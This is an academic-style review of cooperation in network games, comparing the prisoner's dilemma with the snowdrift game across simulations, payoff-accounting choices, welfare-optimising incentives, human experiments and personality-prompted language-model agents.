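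In *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, Ichinose and Sayama (2014) tested how much this matters by simulating 5,000 players who all started as defectors and occasionally switched strategy at random. They ran the simulations with the weak game and then with a donation game in which c = b − 1. Both games have R = 1, P = 0 and T = b, but S is 0 in the weak game and 1 − b in the donation game. Cooperation was much lower in the donation game and survived only when b was close to 1.1. Results for the weak game may therefore be a poor guide to the prisoner's dilemma used here, where S is clearly below P.

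### Adding payoffs up or averaging them

Santos and Pacheco reported in 2005 that scale-free networks support much more cooperation than lattices in both the weak prisoner's dilemma and the one-parameter snowdrift game. Santos et al. (2006) found that cooperation increased as players' numbers of neighbours became more unequal, in every dilemma they studied. The 2005 result depends on players comparing their total payoffs from all neighbours, which gives well-connected players an advantage.

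A hub with ten neighbours, using the payoffs from earlier, shows why this helps cooperators. A defecting hub earns 50 if all its neighbours cooperate. But its success leads them to copy it, and once they all defect, it earns only 10 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0 in the snowdrift game. A cooperating hub whose neighbours all copy it earns 30 in both games. If the two hubs are neighbours, the defecting one is then likely to copy the cooperating one.

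In *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007) simulate a weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.5. The last defecting hub switched to cooperation after about 16,000 sweeps, and its neighbours soon followed. Anyone who stopped the simulation before then would have underestimated the final level of cooperation.

Averaging payoffs over neighbours can reverse which player copies the other. For example, a cooperating hub may have ten neighbours, four of them cooperators, while one of its defecting neighbours has only two neighbours, both cooperators.

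| Payoff compared | Prisoner's dilemma: hub, defector | Snowdrift game: hub, defector |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12, 10 | 18, 10 |
| Average | 1.2, 5 | 1.8, 5 |

If players compare sums, the defector may copy the hub. If they compare averages, the hub may copy the defector.

Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci, in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, repeated Santos and Pacheco's simulations with 10,000 players. They also found high cooperation in both games when payoffs were summed, but cooperation fell to about the level found on lattices and random networks when payoffs were averaged.

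Szolnoki and colleagues found a similar contrast in the weak prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators dominated for every b between 1 and 2 when payoffs were summed, but almost died out for b above 1.2 when payoffs were averaged. Both groups also tried measures between the sum and the average, and cooperation fell steadily as the measure moved towards the average.

At b = 1.5, Szolnoki and colleagues found that hubs mostly kept cooperating during this decline, until payoffs were almost completely averaged. However, the hubs switched strategies more often, so they were less able to spread cooperation.

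Summed payoffs can also make cooperation fragile. Once cooperation was established, Tomassini and colleagues switched one to five cooperating hubs to defection and gave the population 6,000 time steps to recover. Under the replicator rule, about a sixth of the prisoner's dilemma runs and a third of the snowdrift runs did not return to their earlier state. With averaged payoffs, the same disturbance had no noticeable effect.

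The choice between summing and averaging payoffs matters less when players have more neighbours, at least if cooperators start out rare. As the average degree rose from 4 to 16 in Ichinose and Sayama's simulations, cooperation fell with summed payoffs and rose with averaged ones. New cooperators do better with few links when players compare sums, because they then face fewer defectors, but when players compare averages, more links give the few cooperators more chances to connect with each other.

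Summing a player's payoffs makes sense if each additional neighbour gives the player another full interaction. Tomassini and colleagues point out that averaging may be a better approximation if well-connected people see each neighbour less often or if maintaining each relationship takes resources. If averaging changes only what players compare, the total payoff of a given strategy profile is still the sum over all links.

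### Adding the same amount to every payoff

*Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci, 2009) analyses another problem with summed payoffs. Adding h to every entry in the payoff matrix raises a player's total by h times its degree. For players i and j with degrees kᵢ and kⱼ, the difference between j's payoff and i's therefore changes by h(kⱼ − kᵢ). This change is zero when their degrees are equal and otherwise favours the player with more neighbours.

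Suppose a defecting hub in the snowdrift game has ten neighbours, one of whom cooperates. The hub earns 5. The cooperator is linked to the hub and two other cooperators, so it earns 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, and the hub may copy it. Adding 1 to every payoff raises the hub's total to 15 and the cooperator's to 10. The cooperator may now copy the hub, although every player's best reply is unchanged.

Luthi and colleagues simulated this effect in hawk-dove games with 4,900 players and an average degree of 4. They started with R = 1 and P = 0, then either added 1 to every payoff or subtracted 1 from every payoff. After the subtraction, scale-free networks seemed to support less cooperation than lattices. After the addition, they did not support much more cooperation than random networks, and results varied widely between runs. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tomassini and colleagues found that subtracting 1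 reduced cooperation. After they added 5, some runs had high cooperation and others collapsed into defection.

Converting payoffs to the T–S plane therefore affects the two games differently on these networks. It subtracts 1 from every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma used here before rescaling, but subtracts nothing in the snowdrift game, where P is already 0. A defecting hub with ten defecting neighbours earns 10 in the original prisoner's dilemma and 0 in the converted one.

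To fix this, Luthi and colleagues propose subtracting a player's guaranteed minimum from its payoff on each link. The guaranteed minimum is the most a player can be sure of getting whatever the neighbour does. A player can guarantee P by defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and S by cooperating in the snowdrift game. Adding a constant to every payoff in the matrix raises the guaranteed minimum by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels the constant.

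The guaranteed minimum is 1 in both games used here. The repair therefore treats them alike:

| Payoff after the repair | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| T | 4 | 4 |
| R | 2 | 2 |
| S | −1 | 0 |
| P | 0 | −1 |

With repaired payoffs, adding or subtracting 1 no longer affected the simulations beyond small random differences. Scale-free networks still supported more cooperation than they did with averaged payoffs, but less than with ordinary sums, so Santos and Pacheco's effect remained but was weaker.

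Luthi and colleagues also changed the copying probability, because dividing by the larger degree can make well-connected players slower to copy their neighbours. Consider a cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma with S = 0, surrounded by defectors who each have three cooperating neighbours. If the cooperator has three neighbours, it is certain to copy one of them when it updates its strategy under the Santos-Pacheco rule. If it has six, the probability is only 1/2, although it faces twice as many successful defectors. The new rule divides by the largest possible payoff difference between the two players, which gives a probability of 1 in both cases.

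### When more cooperation lowers the total

Total payoff depends on how cooperators are arranged as well as on their share of the population. The link between cooperation and total payoff can be even weaker when an institution pays to promote cooperation. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* defines social welfare as the population's total payoff minus what the institution spends. It models 50 well-mixed players in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. The institution either rewards every cooperator or punishes every defector.

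In one case, each unit that the institution spends raises a cooperator's payoff by only 0.7, so each unit of reward wastes about 0.43. Each cooperator adds 1 to the total payoff from the game. Welfare is highest, at about 0.24 per player, with a reward of about 1.2, when about half the players cooperate. Raising the reward to 2 would reduce welfare to 0.14 per player, even if everyone then cooperated.

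Punishment is more wasteful because it reduces defectors' payoffs as well as costing the institution money. Welfare is positive only if each unit spent reduces a defector's payoff by more than 2. When each unit reduces the payoff by 3, the best punishment is about 1.6, and about 80% of players cooperate.

The study found a similar conflict when players gave up some of their payoff to reward or punish each other. Punishment usually produced more cooperation but lower welfare than reward. Making punishment more powerful without changing how much the punisher gave up usually lowered welfare further.

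*Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* tests rewards on a lattice of 10,000 players in a weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.8. Players copied their highest-earning neighbour. In one scheme, the institution rewarded only cooperators who had fewer than three cooperating neighbours. Among the rewards that brought cooperation above 90%, a reward of about 2.6 per rewarded player had the lowest total cost to the institution, but a reward of about 3.0 gave the highest welfare. This result does not show that more cooperation lowered welfare.

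Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, derive the best incentives for well-mixed donation games and public goods games, in which players contribute to a shared pool. They prove that the best reward is either zero or, when selection is strong, close to the amount that exactly cancels the defectors' advantage. For 100 players with b = 2, c = 1 and an efficiency of 0.8, the best reward is zero under weak selection and jumps towards this amount, about 1.28, once selection is strong enough. Multiplying payoffs changes the strength of selection under the Fermi rule, so the payoff scale can determine whether any reward is worthwhile.

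The welfare measure also depends on convergence time. It adds up payoffs, minus spending, over every step until one strategy takes over, but leaves out what players earn afterwards. A reward that cancels the defectors' advantage makes the contest last longer, which can raise this total. With 100 players and extremely strong selection, such a reward gives about 1.7 times the welfare of a slightly larger one that makes cooperators almost certain to win quickly. The larger reward could be better if payoffs were counted over a longer period, because everyone would go on cooperating.

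These three studies cover the prisoner's dilemma and related games, but not the snowdrift game. A calculation for the ring of six suggests that the same reward could have very different effects in the two games. Under full cooperation, each player could gain 4 by defecting in either game, so each needs a reward of at least 4 to keep cooperating. If each unit spent delivers only 0.7, rewarding all six wastes about 10.3 and leaves welfare at 25.7. Without rewards, best replies lead to welfare of 12 in the prisoner's dilemma and either 24 or 36 in the snowdrift game. The reward therefore more than doubles welfare in the prisoner's dilemma. In the snowdrift game, it raises welfare slightly from 24 or lowers it by more than a quarter from 36.

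## Do people and language-model agents behave differently in the two games?

In a laboratory comparison, pairs of students cooperated more and earned more in the snowdrift game than in the prisoner's dilemma. Large experiments on networks have mostly used the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation usually falls to between 20% and 40% whatever the network. Language-model agents with assigned personalities also did somewhat better in the snowdrift game, but the gap in cooperation was smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same game.

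### Pairs of students

In *Human cooperation in social dilemmas*, Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues (2007) had 96 students in Lausanne each play 12 rounds with one anonymous partner. Half the pairs played a prisoner's dilemma with T = 400, R = 300, P = 0 and S = −100. The other half played a snowdrift game with T = 300, R = 200, S = 100 and P = 0. The four payoffs average 150 in both games, but full cooperation pays more in the prisoner's dilemma, so the games differ by more than a swap of S and P.

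| Result over 12 rounds | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative moves | 29% | 48% |
| Cooperative moves at the one-round equilibrium | 0% | 50% |
| Average earnings | About 1,043 | About 1,742 |
| Earnings at the one-round equilibrium | 0 | 1,800 |
| Earnings under full cooperation | 3,600 | 2,400 |

Snowdrift players earned two-thirds more than prisoner's dilemma players, although full cooperation would have paid them a third less. Repeated play raised cooperation and earnings above the one-round equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the snowdrift game. The average earnings combine separate figures for women and men.

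Snowdrift players could have earned the full 2,400 by taking turns to cooperate, because S + T = 2R. Few seem to have done so. Their earnings imply that at least one partner cooperated in about 73% of rounds, the same rate as if each player had cooperated independently 48% of the time.

Play settled quickly in both games. Cooperation was highest in the first round and showed no significant trend after that.

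About half the players followed something like tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, or "Pavlov", which repeats a move after a high payoff and switches after a low one. These players earned more than the rest in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma, women cooperated more than men and earned 1,441 on average, while men earned 783. In the snowdrift game, women and men earned almost the same.

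Only the four highest earners in each game received prize money. Kümmerli and colleagues accept that other rewards or payoffs might change how much people cooperate. They expect the effect to be the same in both games, but they did not test this.

### The prisoner's dilemma on large networks

In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) placed 169 students on a square lattice with eight neighbours each. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. These payoffs make the game a weak prisoner's dilemma. As in most models, each player made the same move against all neighbours.

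The students first played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours. Cooperation started above 50% and levelled off after about 25 rounds. They then played 60 rounds in which their neighbours changed every time, and cooperation stayed at around 20%. When they returned to fixed neighbours, cooperation started at 32% and soon fell back to a similar level. Fixed neighbours therefore encouraged people to try cooperating, but made little difference to the level at which cooperation settled.

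Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, repeated the test with 1,229 people and the same payoffs. They placed 625 people on a lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 on a network where people had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Cooperation followed nearly the same path in both groups, falling from about 60% to about 40% within a few rounds and then slowly to about 30%. Many copying models instead predict much more cooperation on the second network, because of its hubs. If cooperators were scattered at random, 30% cooperation would give an average payoff of 2.7 per interaction, compared with 7 under full cooperation.

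In both experiments, the same people played with fixed and with changing neighbours, so what they learned in one part could have affected how they played in the next. But *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (2012) also found no significant difference between spatial and non-spatial versions of the game in the level of cooperation or in how people changed their moves.

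### Do people copy success?

Grujić and colleagues checked whether their students had imitated the best neighbour. In simulations of that rule on the same lattice, cooperation either disappeared or took over almost completely, and never settled near the level in the experiment. More than 70% of the students' moves matched the move of their most successful neighbour. But there were only two moves to choose from, and about as many moves matched when the researchers randomly shuffled the students' positions in the data.

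Most students' behaviour was better described as what Grujić and colleagues call "moody conditional cooperation". Students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated. Students who had just defected were unlikely to cooperate, and became slightly less likely to do so as more neighbours cooperated. In the final part of the experiment, 91 students fitted this description, 69 always or mostly defected, and 9 always or mostly cooperated. The three groups earned similar amounts, so none had a clear reason to change.

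Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same pattern on both of their networks. Players could see their neighbours' payoffs, but payoff differences did not predict the players' next moves.

Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tested the role of payoffs more directly by hiding neighbours' earnings from some players. In groups of 16, 144 people played 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma (T = 6, R = 5, P = 1, S = 0) on small lattices where each player had four neighbours. Five groups saw their neighbours' moves and earnings, while four saw only the moves. In both conditions, cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% within ten rounds, and the distributions of cooperation and earnings across players did not differ significantly between conditions.

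Individual decisions did differ. When people could see earnings, they were more likely to change their move the further they were behind their neighbours, as copying models assume. The effect on cooperation was small compared with that of a person's own last move:

| Factor | Estimated change in the chance of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Having cooperated in the last round | +35 percentage points |
| Each additional neighbour who cooperated | +2.7 percentage points |
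| Seeing neighbours' earnings | −3.8 percentage points |

Grujić and Lenaerts note that frustration at being behind could produce the same pattern without any deliberate copying.

Grujić and Lenaerts used the payoffs of a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, adding 1 to every payoff. The ratio b/c therefore exceeds the number of neighbours, which is the condition for cooperators to take over under death-birth copying. Rand and colleagues proposed in 2014 that the same condition would stabilise cooperation among people, so Grujić and Lenaerts expected 45% to 60% cooperation. They observed 30% to 40%, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators. But the condition was derived for very large networks, and the networks in this experiment had only 16 players.

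### What the experiments imply for copying models

Moody conditional cooperation can explain why the network made so little difference. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, 2012) simulated players who behaved like the students on the lattice and found that network structure did not change cooperation relative to a well-mixed population. The experiment with 1,229 people then confirmed this prediction.

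Other update rules fit the same pattern. In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation generally depends on the network when players copy neighbours who earn more, but not when players ignore their neighbours' payoffs. Three rules of the second kind make different predictions about how much people cooperate:

- Under best replies, everyone eventually defects if S is below P, so this rule misses the cooperation that persists in experiments.
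- If players copy a random neighbour regardless of payoff, the average level of cooperation stays where it started, so this rule misses the decline.
- Under reinforcement learning, players repeat moves that paid at least as much as they hoped for. If they hope for something between P and R, cooperation can settle at 30% to 40%, close to what people do.

Models in which players copy others based on payoffs therefore seem to predict poorly how networks affect anonymous people in the prisoner's dilemma. They may still suit other settings, such as populations of microbes, where a higher payoff means more offspring.

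This conclusion may not extend to the snowdrift game. Best replies don't depend on neighbours' payoffs there either, but they lead to different outcomes on different networks. A ring of six ends up with two or three cooperators, while in a star the hub is either the only cooperator or the only defector. So people who responded only to their neighbours' moves could still cooperate more on some networks than on others.

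Snowdrift experiments that could test this seem to be rare. One of the closest is *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly* (2013), in which students at Wenzhou University played repeated snowdrift games in groups of five, with and without punishment. Everyone in a group played everyone else, so the experiment can't show how people behave with only a few neighbours in a larger network.

The large prisoner's dilemma experiments also made people choose one move for all their neighbours, so someone who wanted to punish a defector had to defect against cooperative neighbours as well. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) points to evidence that people on fixed networks cooperate more when they can choose separately for each neighbour. The finding that networks make little difference may therefore depend partly on this restriction.

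### Language-model agents on networks

*NetworkGames* (Xuan Qiu, 2025) let agents choose a move separately for each neighbour. The agents ran on LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small language model, and each received a written description of one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Before each move, an agent saw the payoffs, its history with that neighbour, the neighbour's personality type, and the share of its neighbours that had cooperated in the last round.

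Fifty agents played 20 rounds on each of four networks. One was a regular network in which every agent had four neighbours. Two were small-world networks, which started from a regular pattern and had links rewired at random with a probability of 0.1 or 0.5. The fourth was scale-free. Both games used the same payoff matrices as here.

Each cell below shows the share of links on which both agents cooperated, followed by the average payoff per agent per round. With four neighbours, an agent would earn 12 per round under full cooperation.

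| Network | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 47.8%; 10.17 | 56.8%; 11.14 |
| Small-world, rewiring 0.1 | 45.6%; 9.94 | 48.0%; 10.55 |
| Small-world, rewiring 0.5 | 36.7%; 9.48 | 44.0%; 10.13 |
| Scale-free | 42.0%; 9.64 | 50.3%; 10.05 |

(The scale-free network had 96 links instead of 100. The prisoner's dilemma payoff is adjusted for this, but it is unclear whether the snowdrift payoff is.)

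These figures understate how often agents cooperated because they exclude links where only one agent cooperated. On the regular network, the payoffs imply that agents cooperated in about 67% of moves in the prisoner's dilemma and 75% in the snowdrift game.

Agents earned more in the snowdrift game on every network, mostly because they behaved differently. If the agents on the regular network had kept their prisoner's dilemma moves, swapping the two lowest payoffs would have raised the average only from 10.17 to about 10.43. The rest of the rise to 11.14 came from fewer links on which both agents defected. In isolated pairs, agents earned almost the same in both games, about 2.17 per interaction. They cooperated on close to half of their moves in each game, and at that level the swap makes little difference to the total.

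The difference between the games may still be partly due to chance. Xuan Qiu repeated the prisoner's dilemma simulations with two other random seeds, which changed the networks and the placement of personalities. On the regular network, mutual cooperation was 47.8%, 64.6% and 52.1% in the three runs. The highest is above the 56.8% reported for the snowdrift game, which has no comparable repeats.

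The ranking of the networks is more consistent. In all three prisoner's dilemma runs, and with 100 or 300 agents, the regular network had the most mutual cooperation, and the small-world network with more rewiring had less than the one with less rewiring. Qiu argues that tight clusters in the regular network protect cooperators, while long-range links expose them to defectors. But the paper's own measurements contradict this, because the regular network had the lowest clustering coefficient of the four, at 0.09, compared with 0.34 for the small-world network with less rewiring. The regular network was also the only one in which every agent had the same number of neighbours, which could explain its higher cooperation instead.

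### How much depends on the assigned personality

The agents' cooperation came largely from their personality descriptions. In pairs playing the prisoner's dilemma, "feeling" types cooperated 76% of the time and "thinking" types 22%. When Qiu removed all personality information, cooperation fell to 7%. Hiding the history of play barely changed cooperation, which suggests that the agents, unlike people in repeated games, reciprocated little.

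The personality of hubs also affected cooperation. In the scale-free prisoner's dilemma, giving the best-connected tenth of agents a sociable, caring personality raised mutual cooperation from 43.8% to 67.5%, while a commanding, goal-driven personality lowered it to 28%. Both effects had the same direction with other random seeds, but with one seed the sociable hubs raised cooperation by only about six percentage points.

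Agents responded to their neighbours' moves, as people do. When agents were not told how many neighbours had cooperated, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma dropped to about 24% on all four networks, and the differences between networks almost disappeared. But while people in the network experiments started out cooperative and became less so, mutual cooperation among agents was low in the first few rounds and then rose.

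The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of game. On the regular network, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was 47.8% with LLaMA, 14.3% with a small Gemma model and 6.3% with a small Qwen model. Qiu warns against applying the results to human society, because the agents' personalities are statistical mimicry. The three small models also differed so widely that it is hard to predict how larger ones would play.
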